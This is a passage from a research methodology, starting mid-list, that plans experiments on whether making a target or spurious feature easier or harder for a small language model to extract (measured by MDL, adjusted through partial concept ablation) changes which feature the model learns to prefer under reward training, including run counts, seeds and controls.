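2. Measure MDL for both features on every copy. The target's should fall with more training, while the spurious feature's, already low, should hardly move.
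3. Check that the copies still write increasing and decreasing sequences equally often in all four groups of prompts.
4. Train every copy on the same rewards, with several shares of counter-examples and several random seeds, and test it on all four groups.

Asking about both features equally often matters because training on the target alone might teach the model that the target is important, as well as how to detect it. The third step rules out another explanation, that the extra training made a copy more likely to sample the rewarded response to s-only prompts. Such a copy would learn more from the same counter-examples, whatever its MDL. Some copies should also get the same amount of extra training on an unrelated question, to test whether any additional training changes the outcome.

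Testing every combination of four amounts of extra training and four shares of counter-examples, with five seeds each, would take 80 runs of a 15-million-parameter model, plus the controls. If the standard deviation of average reward across seeds is 0.1, five seeds per condition can distinguish two conditions whose average rewards differ by about 0.15.

The experimenter could also make the spurious feature harder to detect. They could adapt concept ablation by shrinking the activation along $v$ to a half or a tenth of its size instead of removing it, and keep the change in place for both the MDL measurement and the training. If extractability causes the model's preference, then making the target easier to detect or the spurious feature harder to detect should move the model towards the target and lower the share of counter-examples it needs. If MDL changes as planned but the model keeps the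 same preference, extractability was only a marker for something else, such as how prominent a feature is in the prompt.
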